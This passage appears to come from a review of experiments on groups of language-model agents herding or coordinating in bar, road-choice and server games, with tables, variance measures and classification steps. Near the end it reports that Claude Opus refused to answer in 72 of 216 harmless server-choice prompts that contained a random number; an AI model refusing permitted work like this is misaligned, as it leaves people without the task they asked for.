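Delays would push attendance slightly above the threshold. Agents outside don't receive the crowding signal, so they may keep arriving. An agent at the centre of the bar needs at least five moves to get out. If it stays still in 42.4 percent of steps, leaving takes about nine steps on average, even when every move is towards the exit. It counts towards attendance until it is out. The grid also prevents the sudden swings of the ordinary bar game, because agents spread over 2,500 cells cannot all walk in at once.

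An attendance slightly above 12 also means the bar was uncomfortable for much of the later part of each run. Mori and Johnson point out that Takata and colleagues did not compare the agents with analytical baselines or measure how often the bar was overcrowded. A suitable comparison would be simulated walkers on the same grid that head for the bar when outside it, head for the exit when it is crowded, and stay put as often as the agents did.

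Takata and colleagues also looked for inertia among the agents who were inside when the bar first became crowded. Those who stayed for the next 50 steps had already been inside significantly longer than those who left. Takata and colleagues suggest that time already spent in the bar made agents less willing to leave.

Distance to the exit is a weak alternative explanation on its own, since 50 steps is plenty of time to walk out. But when exactly 12 agents are in the bar, one departure makes it comfortable again. Recent arrivals are probably nearest the edge, so they can get out first, and the others then have no reason to leave. Agents who seldom leave under any conditions will also have been there longer when crowding starts. A test for inertia would have to compare agents at the same distance from the exit during periods when the bar stayed crowded.

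### Why the agents outside stopped moving

An agent outside the bar receives the same line in its prompt whether the bar is empty or full. Yet agents outside stayed in place in 39.0 percent of steps when the bar was uncrowded and in 81.2 percent when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for conditions to improve, which requires the agents to have information that the bar is crowded.

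Agents outside the bar could have found out that it was crowded in two ways. An agent that has left a crowded bar may note the crowding in its memory, and it can tell others nearby. Agents still inside can't tell anyone outside, even one cell away, because messages don't cross the boundary, so what the agents outside learn may be out of date.

Timing could also explain the difference. The bar is uncrowded at the beginning of a run, when many agents are still on their way to it. It is crowded mostly later, when most of the agents still outside have settled into groups. Suppose that agents on their way stay put in 20 percent of steps and agents in waiting groups in 85 percent. If 70 percent of the agents outside are on their way early in the run and 6 percent later, the average rate of staying put rises from about 39 to 81 percent. These assumed numbers reproduce the reported difference without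 any agent knowing about the crowd.

They also found that agents approaching from outside moved faster when the bar was crowded than when it was not, and slowed down only near its edge. This fits poorly with the idea that agents knew about the crowd, because an agent that had heard about it would have little reason to hurry.

The recorded messages and memories could settle whether agents outside the bar learned from messages that it was crowded or just behaved differently as the run went on. Later in each run, attendance repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the same agents were outside during crowded and uncrowded periods only a few steps apart. If they stayed outside more often when the bar was crowded, and only after hearing from someone who had left, they were getting information from the messages. If their behaviour didn't change at the crossings, the passage of time is the better explanation.

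### Clustering and the library

Takata and colleagues report that agents consistently formed a cluster before they entered the bar. The researchers counted a cluster as formed once more than 60 percent of the agents were within 10 cells of the group's average position, and counted the group as having entered the bar once more than 60 percent were inside.

That order is almost inevitable. Thirteen agents inside a bar 10 cells wide are normally also within 10 cells of the group's average position, and agents walking in from all sides get that close before they reach the bar. The length of the delay is more informative, because even a corner of the grid is only about 40 moves from the bar, yet groups were still standing outside at step 250. Some of these agents wrote that they were waiting for others to join them, so the gathering was not just a side effect of walking.

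A second version of the experiment, in which Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library and kept everything else the same, supports this. Agents tended to enter the library individually, and the delay between clustering and crowding was centred on zero. The word "together", prominent in the messages about the bar, was absent or much rarer in those about the library.

This is the best-controlled result in the study because only the venue changed. The grid and message channel stayed the same, so they can't fully explain the clustering, which must depend partly on what GPT-4o associates with bars. The agents probably weren't just recognising a famous puzzle, since shortening "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" did not fundamentally change their behaviour.

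But agents also walked to the library. The spontaneous motivation to visit the bar that Takata and colleagues describe may be partly a tendency to approach the only place the prompt mentions. They don't report whether attendance settled at the same level in the library, which would have shown whether the clustering affected crowding. When a prompt contains no payoffs, the venue's name can give agents a motive. Other experimenters could test how much the name matters by running the same rules with several venues.

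### Hashtags and group exits

In the later stages of one run, agents began adding hashtags such as "#collaboration" and "#positivity" to their messages, and these spread from group to group. Takata and colleagues lined up all ten runs at the first appearance of a hashtag and found that the rate at which agents left the bar dropped sharply around that time. The drop began several steps before the first hashtag, so the hashtag can't have started it. They acknowledge this in their discussion and suggest that hashtags expressed an agreement that was already forming, although in their analysis they say that hashtags play a critical role in keeping agents inside.

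Each run has only one first hashtag, so the comparison is based on ten events. If the program had deleted hashtags from the messages in half of the runs before delivering them, a difference in exit rates between the two halves would have shown that hashtags had an effect.

The clearest example of agents dividing up places by talking comes from a single extra run with different starting positions. The agents gathered outside the bar, talked at length and entered together. Several subgroups then discussed the situation and left, which made the bar comfortable for the rest. In the main experiment, one agent also left with the stated aim of making room. Such exits can therefore happen when agents can talk, but Takata and colleagues report no runs with messages turned off, so their results don't show how often agents would leave without them. All of the runs used one model from 2024.

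### Watching without talking

Ilami and Heydari did the reverse and allowed no messages. After the first round of their bar game, the program added a number of one-way links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices but not its payoffs. With ten agents there are 90 possible links. In the first part of the experiment, the program placed between 0 and 90 links at random. In the second, it always used 40 links but arranged them in four ways:

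- In the hub network, a few agents had many more links than the others.
- In the regular network, every agent watched four others.
- In the expander network, links ran across the whole group, so that behaviour could spread quickly.
- In the barbell network, two tightly linked groups were joined by a narrow bridge.

Ilami and Heydari ran each condition 12 times. The table gives the group's total points, in which later rounds again count slightly less, and the equivalent number of points per round. The rows in italics show what simple patterns of play would earn under the study's payoffs.

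| Condition or pattern of play | Discounted total | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 192 | 15.0 |
| 25 random links | 196 | 15.3 |
| 70 random links | 154 | 12.0 |
| All 90 links | 125 | 9.7 |
| 40 links, hub | 163 | 12.7 |
| 40 links, expander | 151 | 11.8 |
| 40 links, regular | 124 | 9.7 |
| 40 links, barbell | 110 | 8.6 |
| *Everyone stays home* | 128 | 10.0 |
| *Symmetric mixed equilibrium* | 128 | 10.0 |
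| *Each agent goes with probability 0.6* | 375 | 29.3 |
| *Each agent tosses a fair coin* | 510 | 39.8 |
| *Exactly six go every round* | 821 | 64.0 |

A few links did no harm, but the group's total earnings fell as more were added. With all 90 links, the group earned slightly less than if everyone had stayed home. The agents already knew the attendance, so the links added only information about who had gone, which the agents could in principle have used to set up a rota.

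Ilami and Heydari argue that watching others correlates agents' choices, so that too many or too few go at once. That is plausible, but the points totals can't show whether too many or too few went. Agents with more links also get longer prompts. Researchers could measure the effect of the extra text by showing agents the choices of players from an unrelated game.

The hub group earned nearly 50 percent more than the barbell group, a gap of about four standard errors, so the choice of network mattered. But the hub group still did worse than the group with no links, so choosing a good network avoided only part of the damage that watching caused. Every group earned far less than it would have by tossing fair coins.

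The explanation for the ranking is less certain. Ilami and Heydari suggest that the barbell did badly because the agents in each half settled into their own bad habits, and that well-mixed networks are safer. But by their own measure of mixing speed, the regular network mixed fastest, and its result in the bar game was statistically indistinguishable from the barbell's. The ranking more closely follows how unequally links were spread among agents. The hub and the expander did better than the two networks where agents had nearly equal numbers of links. Seeing unequal numbers of neighbors may have helped identical agents choose differently. Four networks are too few to establish this, and Ilami and Heydari give the same warning about any single network property.

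Ilami and Heydari also tested when to reveal the links. Delaying most of them to later rounds lowered the total from 196 to 155 with a budget of 25 links, and from 154 to 104 with a budget of 70. If watching others is harmful, the delay should have helped, because the early rounds count the most. They regard the timing results as exploratory.

Individual choices also suggest how the links affected agents. An agent was 10 percentage points less likely to go if all the agents it could watch had gone in the previous round than if none had. For the agents it couldn't watch, the difference was 46 points. Ilami and Heydari interpret the first figure as avoidance, which suits a game that rewards being different. But agents also reacted to total attendance, which includes both watched and unwatched agents, and the two groups were similar in size on average. The much weaker reaction to watched agents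 therefore suggests that seeing others go offset much of the crowd's deterrent effect, which would be a form of copying.

In *Minority game with local interactions due to the presence of herding behavior*, Cajueiro and De Camargo simulated players who imitate neighbours they believe to be better informed, and found that the group did worse than in the standard game.

Some of the swings in attendance may instead come from the model's tendency to alternate between actions. Lorè and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, which changed its action in 99.5 percent of Snowdrift transitions when there were no messages. It alternated almost as consistently in a game where one action is always better. With messages, the rate in Snowdrift fell to 12.6 percent. Testing a second model would show whether watching others harms agents that don't have this tendency.

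### The missing comparison

Takata and colleagues always let agents exchange messages, while Ilami and Heydari never did. The two studies also differ in model, payoffs, group size and whether choices are simultaneous, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of messages. They do show that attendance can hover around a crowding threshold when agents can exchange messages, and that seeing more of the others' choices can make a group worse off. Neither these two studies nor Shi and colleagues' study of announced plans tests whether messages reduce overcrowding in an El Farol game.

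The easiest first step would be to repeat Takata and colleagues' experiment without delivering the messages. Agents would still write them, so the length of their replies would hardly change. If attendance still settled just above 12, the messages would not be needed to explain it. With 20 agents and 1,000 steps, each run would take 20,000 replies.

An ordinary bar game would give a clearer answer for less money, because ten agents playing 100 rounds make only 1,000 choices. It would need four conditions with the same payoffs and attendance reports:

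- Agents choose without any messages.
- Agents write private notes before choosing, as many times as the talking agents write messages.
- Agents exchange messages, which the program reveals only when everyone has written one.
- Agents write messages but receive ones from the same round of a different run.

The messages in the last condition match real ones in style and length but contain no information about the current group. If overload is lower with real messages than with these substitutes, and no more places are left empty, the agents are using what they tell one another. If half of the runs also had links that let agents see one another's past choices, the experiment would show whether talking counteracts the harm that Ilami and Heydari found from watching.

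## Telling herding from coordination

Average attendance can't distinguish coordination from herding. It is half the group if the bar alternates between empty and full, and also if agents take turns so that half attend each night. Agents are herding if their choices move together.

### Correlated choices and the spread of attendance

If each of N agents goes with probability p, independently of the others, attendance has a variance of Np(1 − p). If the choices of any two agents instead have a correlation of r, each agent's link with each of the other N − 1 adds a further r × p(1 − p). Mori and Johnson derive the total:

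Variance of attendance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If 20 agents each attend independently with probability p = 0.6, attendance has a variance of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 2.19. If the choices of every pair of agents have a correlation of r = 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 19r = 2.9, so it rises to 13.92 and the standard deviation rises to 3.73. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice between two agents, but across 20 it raises the standard deviation of attendance by 70 percent.

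As in the minority game, this correlation can arise without imitation. Suppose every agent goes to the bar with probability 0.755 after some results and 0.445 after others, and the two cases are equally common. Even if the agents choose independently within each round, r is 0.1 over the whole game, because the shared history changes all their probabilities together.

In a bar with 12 places, these swings raise the share of overloaded rounds only from 42 to 48 percent, but they raise the share with 16 or more visitors from 5 to 22 percent. Positive correlation can also make overload less likely when average attendance equals capacity, although Mori and Johnson argue that it makes overload more likely. For example, if 20 agents share two places and each goes with probability 0.1, the bar is overloaded in 32 percent of rounds when they choose independently. When they all make the same choice,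 it is overloaded in only 10 percent of rounds, but all 20 agents turn up in those rounds.

Coordination makes the average correlation between agents, r, only slightly negative. The variance of attendance can't be less than zero, so r can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), which is −0.053 for 20 agents. At that value, attendance is the same in every round, as in a perfect rota. Because r is so close to zero even then, coordination is much easier to detect from the variance of attendance.

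The formula assumes that all agents go equally often. If they don't, the variance under independence is the sum of each agent's p(1 − p), which is smaller than the formula gives. Suppose ten agents go 90 percent of the time and ten go 10 percent of the time. If they choose independently, their attendance has a variance of 1.8, compared with 5 for 20 agents tossing fair coins. An experimenter who compared the first group with the coin-tossers would mistake lasting differences between agents for coordination from round to round.

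A better measure is the variance ratio, which divides the observed variance of attendance by the sum of p(1 − p) over all agents, where p is each agent's own rate of going. Independent agents would produce a ratio near 1. A higher ratio indicates herding, and a lower one indicates that agents are avoiding one another's choices.

### The effective-diversity index

Mori and Johnson measure similarity between agents with an effective-diversity index:

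Index = N² / (sum of squared correlations over all ordered pairs of agents, including each agent with itself)

The index equals N if no two agents' choices are correlated and 1 if all are perfectly correlated. It was about 2.98 out of 3 in the groups of three optimists that overloaded the resource in 89 percent of rounds, and 2.80 in the control group of coin-tossers.

The optimists score well because correlation measures whether choices vary together, and theirs hardly varied. An agent that makes the same choice in every round has an undefined correlation with the others, which Mori and Johnson set to zero, so three agents that always go get a perfect score of 3. The optimists were not quite that uniform, but their correlations reflect only small fluctuations around a very high rate of going. Mori and Johnson warn that such a group can score close to N while its members behave almost identically.

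Coordination also lowers the index, because squaring removes the sign of each correlation. Three agents that take turns using one place have pairwise correlations of −0.5 and score 2, well below the optimists. Two pairs of agents that alternate perfectly score 1, the same as four agents in lockstep. Chance correlations lower the score of three independent agents from 3 to about 2.8 in a 30-round run, but only to about 2.94 in a 100-round run.

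The next table shows what each measure would give for 20 agents sharing ten places in a very long game.

| Pattern of play | Mean attendance | Mean distance from capacity | Agents changing their choice each round | Variance ratio | Effective-diversity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of ten take turns | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| The same ten always go | 10 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 20 |
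| Each agent tosses a fair coin | 10 | 1.8 | 50% | 1 | 20 |
| Everyone goes and nobody goes, in alternate rounds | 10 | 10 | 100% | 20 | 1 |
| Each agent goes with probability 0.95 | 19 | 9 | 9.5% | 1 | 20 |

Unlike the index, the variance ratio distinguishes the rota from the alternating crowd. But it gives a normal score to the bar in the last row, which is nearly always overcrowded, so it needs to be read together with the distance from capacity.

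### A road experiment with four kinds of broadcast

In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, agents with no traffic report swung between the two roads, while agents who received a warning stayed on the crowded one. The setup resembles a minority game because the less-used road is always faster. A road with n of the N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If p is the share of drivers on one of the roads, the average driver takes

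60 + 160(p − 1/2)² minutes.

An even split therefore gives 60 minutes, and 50 drivers tossing fair coins would average 60.8.

The main experiment had ten runs of 60 rounds for each of four daily broadcasts, with 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents per run and the model's reasoning mode turned off. The program assigned roads at random in the first round. After that, each agent's prompt contained the rules, its own roads and travel times from the last five days, and a line about how much it minded delays. The prompt also told the agent to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The broadcasts were:

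- no report
- yesterday's travel times on both roads
- a tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday
- the same tip with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, which might then become congested

In the table, imbalance is the average distance between a road's share of drivers and one half, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. The first three result columns are medians over the ten runs, and the others are means.

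| Broadcast | Travel time (minutes) | Imbalance | Drivers changing roads each round | Drivers choosing yesterday's emptier road | Excess minutes from average bias | Excess minutes from variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 0.48 | 99% | 96% | 34.1 | 0.1 |
| Travel times | 71 | 0.23 | 66% | 69% | about 6 | about 5 |
| Tip | 64 | 0.13 | 71% | 54% | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 0.47 | 7% | 4% | about 34 | 0.2 |

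About half the agents followed the tip when it was broadcast on its own, which made it the best of the four broadcasts. But the agents were still herding. The share following the tip varied from round to round about five times as much as it would have if they had chosen independently, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between any two agents.

### Why the warning kept agents on the crowded road

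The warning gives each agent a sensible reason to stay where it is, because if many drivers are about to switch to the emptier road, the crowded one should clear. But all 50 agents receive the same warning and nearly all draw the same conclusion, so hardly anyone switches and the forecast turns out wrong. The emptier road remains empty, and the next day's broadcast names it again and repeats the warning.

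When 47 drivers use one road and three use the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A single driver who switched would be the fourth on the other road and take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. This split is therefore not an equilibrium, whereas overcrowding can be one in a bar game that rewards staying home only during an overload.

The agents had some evidence that the warning was wrong. In matching runs with 20 agents, the few who tried the emptier road and had a fast journey almost always went back to the crowded one the next day. The tip had again named the road that had been fast for them, and according to the warning it would be crowded. In another version with 50 agents, the broadcast also included the previous day's travel times, so everyone could see how fast the other road had been. This raised the share choosing the emptier road only from 4 to 13 percent, and the median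 travel time fell from 95 to 86 minutes.

Ezaki and colleagues also changed the broadcast halfway through some runs. When travel times replaced the tip and warning, at least 96 percent of agents chose the emptier road in the next round. This only moved the crowd to the other road, but travel times then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes within about five rounds. No agent chose the emptier road in the round after the opposite change, from travel times to the tip and warning. The agents' behaviour therefore depended much more on the current message than on habits formed earlier in the run.

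In one run, 89 percent of the agents' explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the account above, although the agents wrote each explanation only after naming their road. The exact wording of the warning also mattered. All three runs with one paraphrase remained stuck, but none of the three with another met the full criteria for being stuck, and their travel times averaged 83 minutes. All the prompts, including those with no report, told agents to think about other drivers' reactions, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to the warning without that instruction.

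### Average bias and variation over time

The last two columns of the broadcast table divide the time lost, relative to an even split, into two parts. Let f be the share of drivers choosing yesterday's emptier road. A run's average travel time is then

60 + 160[(average of f − 1/2)² + variance of f].

The first term is the extra travel time caused by an average bias towards or away from the emptier road, and the second is the extra travel time caused by that bias changing from round to round. The equation follows from the travel-time formula alone, so it holds however the drivers make their decisions.

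The split can mislead readers who expect a crowd that changes roads to count as "variation". With no report, the crowd changed roads every day, but nearly all of its cost counts as average bias because about 96 percent of agents chose yesterday's emptier road each time. The runs with the warning have almost the same bias cost because only 4 percent chose that road. To tell the two cases apart, a study has to report the average of f itself or the share of drivers who changed roads.

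The variance ratio distinguishes an alternating crowd from a stuck one if it is calculated from the number of drivers on one road. In the runs with no report, where the crowd alternated, the variance of that number was more than 40 times what independent coin tosses would produce. In the runs with the warning, where the crowd was stuck, it was less than twice what independent choice would produce, given how often agents used each road. Correlation within a run therefore detects the alternating crowd but almost entirely misses the stuck one.

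Ezaki and colleagues also compared the agents with a simple learning program that estimates each road's travel time and usually picks the road with the lower estimate. With no report, the learners averaged 61 minutes, compared with 96 for the language-model agents. When they received both roads' travel times, the learners began to oscillate and their average rose to 91 minutes, while the language-model agents' average fell to 71. The same public information can reduce herding in one population and cause it in another. The comparison doesn't cover the warning broadcast, because the program can't read it.

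### Other models and reasoning

The warning also affected other models, but not always enough to leave them stuck on one road. The table shows averages over five runs per setting. GPT-6 Luna is a newer OpenAI model that uses medium reasoning by default.

| Model | Reasoning | Minutes with tip | Minutes with tip and warning | Choosing the emptier road, with tip | Choosing the emptier road, with tip and warning | Stuck runs, with tip | Stuck runs, with tip and warning |
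|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | off | 65 | 94 | 56% | 4% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | low | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | medium | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | off | 68 | 78 | 35% | 19% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | medium | 92 | 90 | 5% | 7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
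| Gemini 3.5 Flash | off | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Claude and Gemini avoided the emptier road even without a warning, so the warning could do less additional harm. It increased the delay from average bias by 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but their responses also became steadier, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes. Judging by travel times alone, the warning barely affected these models, but it roughly halved the share of agents choosing the emptier road.

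Reasoning had opposite effects on the two OpenAI models. It made GPT-5.4 mini less likely to avoid the emptier road under the warning, but GPT-6 Luna got stuck only with reasoning on, and the tip alone was enough to cause this. In one run with the tip at medium reasoning, 88 percent of the Luna agents' explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, so the agents may have come up with the warning themselves. An experimenter therefore has to test each model at the reasoning setting that the experiment will use.

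### Human groups on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people to play the same game in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds. The six groups that received the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that received the tip and warning averaged 61.8. GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

Twenty people choosing roads by coin toss would also average 62.0 minutes, so the human groups avoided herding but did not clearly do better than chance. However, some people usually chose the emptier road and others usually avoided it, and these habits persisted. The correlation between a person's tendency in the first and second half of the game was 0.73 with travel times and 0.81 with the tip and warning. Under the warning, the agents' tendencies were almost identical, and 98 of 100 chose the emptier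 road in fewer than a tenth of rounds.

Lasting differences between people can keep a group balanced without anyone coordinating. If people with these habits had chosen independently each day, their groups would have averaged about 61.5 minutes, slightly better than the actual result. The totals are therefore no evidence that people coordinated from one round to the next.

The comparison between people and agents isn't exact, because people received a bonus for short travel times and only the agents were told to think about how others would react.

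### People and agents on the same roads

In a second experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents. Each group of 20 players included 5, 10 or 15 agents, and there were eight groups of each kind. All received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many or which ones, and the agents' prompts did not mention people.

| Agents in the group | People choosing the emptier road | Imbalance | Minutes, whole group | Minutes, people | Minutes, agents |
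|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 0.07 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.09 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 91% | 0.26 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The agents almost never chose the emptier road, so people took it. In the groups with 15 agents, people chose the emptier road 62 percent of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95 percent of the time in the last ten rounds. If all 15 agents use one road and all five people use the other, the agents take 80 minutes and the people 40, which is close to what happened. An agent that switched alone would have cut its time from 80 to 44 minutes.

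A balanced total can therefore hide herding within a subgroup. In the groups with five agents, all five used the same road in every round that the researchers analysed. The whole group still split slightly more evenly than it would have if everyone had tossed a coin, because the people had adjusted to the agents. An experimenter who mixes models, personas or people has to measure each subgroup separately.

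Ezaki and colleagues did not assign people to group types purely at random, because groups that needed more people started first. This is unlikely to explain the main result, since each of the eight groups with 15 agents was more unbalanced than any group with 5 or 10.

### Overreaction in a number-matching task

Agents can also fail because too many of them respond to an error at once. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies groups of 2 to 17 players who each choose a number and try to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games also by how much. Each group plays ten games of up to 15 rounds. The paper compares human results from a 2011 study by Roberts and Goldstone with those of language-model agents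 running on older models, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3.

All players in this task succeed or fail together and nobody has to give up a place, so it is not a minority game. They don't even need to choose differently, since two players can reach a target of 80 by both choosing 40. But as in the bar game, everybody sees the same error in the group total, and the group overcorrects if they all respond too strongly.

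Maini and colleagues measured how much a group's total changed in response to the last error. A slope of −1 would correct the error exactly. Human groups averaged −0.767 and model groups −1.386. If those slopes applied in every round, a human group whose total was 20 too high would next be about 5 too high, while a model group would be about 8 too low. Small groups of Llama 3.3 agents that reasoned step by step had a slope of −1.864, so they would go from 20 too high to 17 too low and then to 15 too high, and would still be far from the target after many rounds.

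The language-model agents also changed their numbers much more often than people did, even when the total was close to the target. Some people kept one number for a whole game and left the adjustments to others, which no language-model agent did in any condition. When players learned the size of the error, 4 percent of people in groups of two or three kept one number throughout, compared with 12 percent in groups of four to seven and 19 percent in groups of ten or more.

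Volatile groups sometimes succeeded. In groups of four to seven that learned the size of the error, DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step solved 80 percent of games, compared with 64 percent for people. Llama 3.3 agents solved at most 4 percent. Keeping the same choice can also be a problem, as it was in the road experiment. When Maini and colleagues trained another model to change its number less often, groups that stayed put some of the time often solved more games than those that always or almost never did. The share of agents changing their choice is therefore informative only alongside the distance from capacity or the target.

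### Classifying a run as balanced, oscillating or stuck

Ezaki and colleagues fixed the following thresholds before their main runs:

- A run is stuck, or "frozen" in their terms, if imbalance is at least 0.25, no more than 20 percent of agents change roads per round, and the same road has the majority for at least ten rounds in a row.
- A run is oscillating if imbalance is at least 0.25, at least 60 percent of agents change roads per round, and the correlation between a road's share in successive rounds is −0.30 or lower.
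- A run is near equilibrium if imbalance is 0.15 or lower.
- Any other run is partial.

These limits suit two equal roads and 50 agents but need adjusting for other games. Four agents who choose between two places by coin toss have an average imbalance of 0.19, so they would count as partial despite choosing independently. With 50 such agents the average is only 0.056, so a limit of 0.15 is generous. Seven of the ten runs with the tip alone count as near equilibrium, despite the herding described above.

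For a bar game of any size and capacity, an experimenter can classify a run as follows:

1. Set aside the opening rounds (Ezaki and colleagues leave out five) and calculate the average distance between attendance and capacity over the rest.
2. Simulate at least 1,000 runs of the same length with capacity-matching coin flips. If the agents' average distance is no larger than in 95 percent of the simulated runs, call the run balanced.
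3. If the distance is larger, check whether attendance keeps crossing capacity. Call the run oscillating if most agents change their choice each round and high attendance tends to follow low attendance.
4. Call the run stuck if few agents change their choice and attendance stays on the same side of capacity for at least ten rounds. State whether the bar is stuck full or stuck empty.
5. Call anything else mixed and publish a plot of attendance by round.
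6. In a balanced run, calculate the variance ratio. A value well below 1 suggests coordination, and a value near 1 is what independent agents would produce. If the same agents always go and the others never do, the ratio is undefined and the run is a fixed split.
7. Repeat the calculations for each model, persona or other subgroup.

Step 3 can miss slower cycles. If a bar repeatedly fills for two rounds and then empties for two, attendance in successive rounds is uncorrelated and, on average, only half of the agents change their choice per round. Comparing attendance two rounds apart reveals the pattern, because a full bar is always empty two rounds later.

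The labels also don't show when a run narrowly missed another category. Three of the five Claude Haiku runs with the warning had an imbalance above 0.40 but count as partial because between 20.5 and 20.9 percent of agents changed roads per round, and the limit for a stuck run is 20 percent. Publishing the underlying measures with each label lets readers see such cases.

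## Getting identical agents to choose differently

Copies of a model with the same prompt and settings have the same choice probabilities. This is how one warning in the road experiment could keep nearly a whole group on the crowded road. Copies of a model can choose differently only by chance or because their prompts differ.

### What chance alone can achieve

Suppose two agents have one job each, and two servers can each complete one job. If both agents choose the first server with probability p, independently of each other, they choose different servers with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so the pair completes at most 1.5 jobs on average. If a plan assigns each agent a different server, the pair completes both jobs every time. Rewording the shared prompt or changing the temperature only changes p, so neither can raise the average above 1.5.

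An exact fit is rarer in larger groups. If each agent independently attends with probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, attendance equals capacity in 37.5 percent of rounds for four agents and two places, 25 percent for ten agents and six places, and 8 percent for Arthur's 100 people and 60 places.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces the problem to a 1980 proof by Angluin that identical, anonymous computers cannot take on different roles without randomness. In a repeated game, chance differences in the first round give agents different records, which can help them choose differently in later rounds. If all the agents make the same first choice and get the same result, their records stay identical.

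### Nine agents and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured the loss this causes. Nine agents each had one unfinished job and a last chance to request one of two servers or wait. The larger server could complete six jobs and the smaller one two. If a server received too many requests, the program chose by lottery which ones to complete. A crowd at one server therefore left capacity idle at the other but, unlike a crowd in the bar game, did not ruin the service for everyone.

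The larger server had recently recovered from a failure, and the official status report was out of date. The prompt explained how the server might recover and included a record of a job the server had just completed, so every agent had good evidence that it was working. Each agent was instructed to complete its own job and had no group goal.

In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents with this information, all nine agents requested the larger server, so each group completed six jobs when eight were possible. Each agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success, and any one of them would also have done better by switching to the smaller server, where it would have been certain to succeed.

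If each agent independently chooses the larger server with probability p and the smaller one otherwise, the group completes the most jobs at p ≈ 0.74, averaging 7.40. At that probability, it completes all eight jobs in about 54 percent of rounds. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, p is 0.81 and the average is 7.29. Haiku's groups completed 1.4 fewer jobs than the best average possible with independent choice and two fewer than a planned split.

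Ezaki and colleagues then tested five models in 24 groups each. In one condition, every agent also received its own random number between 0 and 1, with no instructions on how to use it.

| Model | Requests for the larger server, out of 216 decisions | Jobs completed, no numbers | Jobs completed, private numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.04 | about 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 6.00 | about 6 |
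| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

The request counts are for the condition without numbers. Gemini's agents had the opposite problem to the others, sending 147 requests to the server with only two places. Sol and Opus reasoned before answering, but this did not spread their requests. Opus refused to answer in 72 of 216 cases when the prompt contained a number, and the program counted each refusal as waiting, so its 5.71 is weak evidence of how it would divide the work.

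Not knowing how many competitors they had does not seem to fully explain why the agents chose alike. When the prompt stated that nine agents remained, Haiku's agents still all chose the larger server. For Luna, adding this statement raised the share choosing that server from 71 to 92 percent with one layout of the status report and lowered it from 100 to 80 percent with another.

The researchers also tested whether agents with identical prompts behave as if each chose independently with the same probabilities. They estimated the choice probabilities in each condition from 11 groups and used them to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would complete. In conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages differed from the observed ones by only 0.056 jobs on average. The choice probabilities were less stable across batches of the same condition. Without the record of a completed job,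 the share of Luna's agents that chose the larger server ranged from 27 to 52 percent between batches.

Crowding onto one server doesn't always waste work. When only six jobs were left, or when agents had a second chance to submit their jobs, the Haiku agents all still chose the larger server and lost nothing. In the bar game, the same unanimity would do much more harm.

### The same numbers, grouped differently

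A private number might help because agents receive different ones, or merely because adding any number changes the prompt. To test this, Ezaki and colleagues used the same 24 random numbers in two conditions. All nine agents in a group saw the same number in one condition and nine different numbers in the other. Across the 24 groups, each number appeared equally often in both conditions, so the 216 prompts were the same and only their grouping changed.

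| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving agents different numbers raised Sol's average by 1.25 jobs and Gemini's by 2.21 compared with giving them no number. Luna's small gain was not statistically significant, and Haiku's agents ignored the numbers. The test did not include Opus.

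In both number conditions, Sol's agents chose the larger server about 73 percent of the time, close to the ideal 74 percent. But this overall share doesn't show that, with a shared number, agents in the same group mostly chose the same server. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent every request to the larger server, and the other seven sent most of theirs to the smaller one and completed only two to four jobs.

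Sol's agents seem to have invented a rule for using their numbers. In a separate run, they never chose the smaller server when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was 0.7 or higher. It is unknown whether they would adjust this cut-off if the servers' capacities were different.

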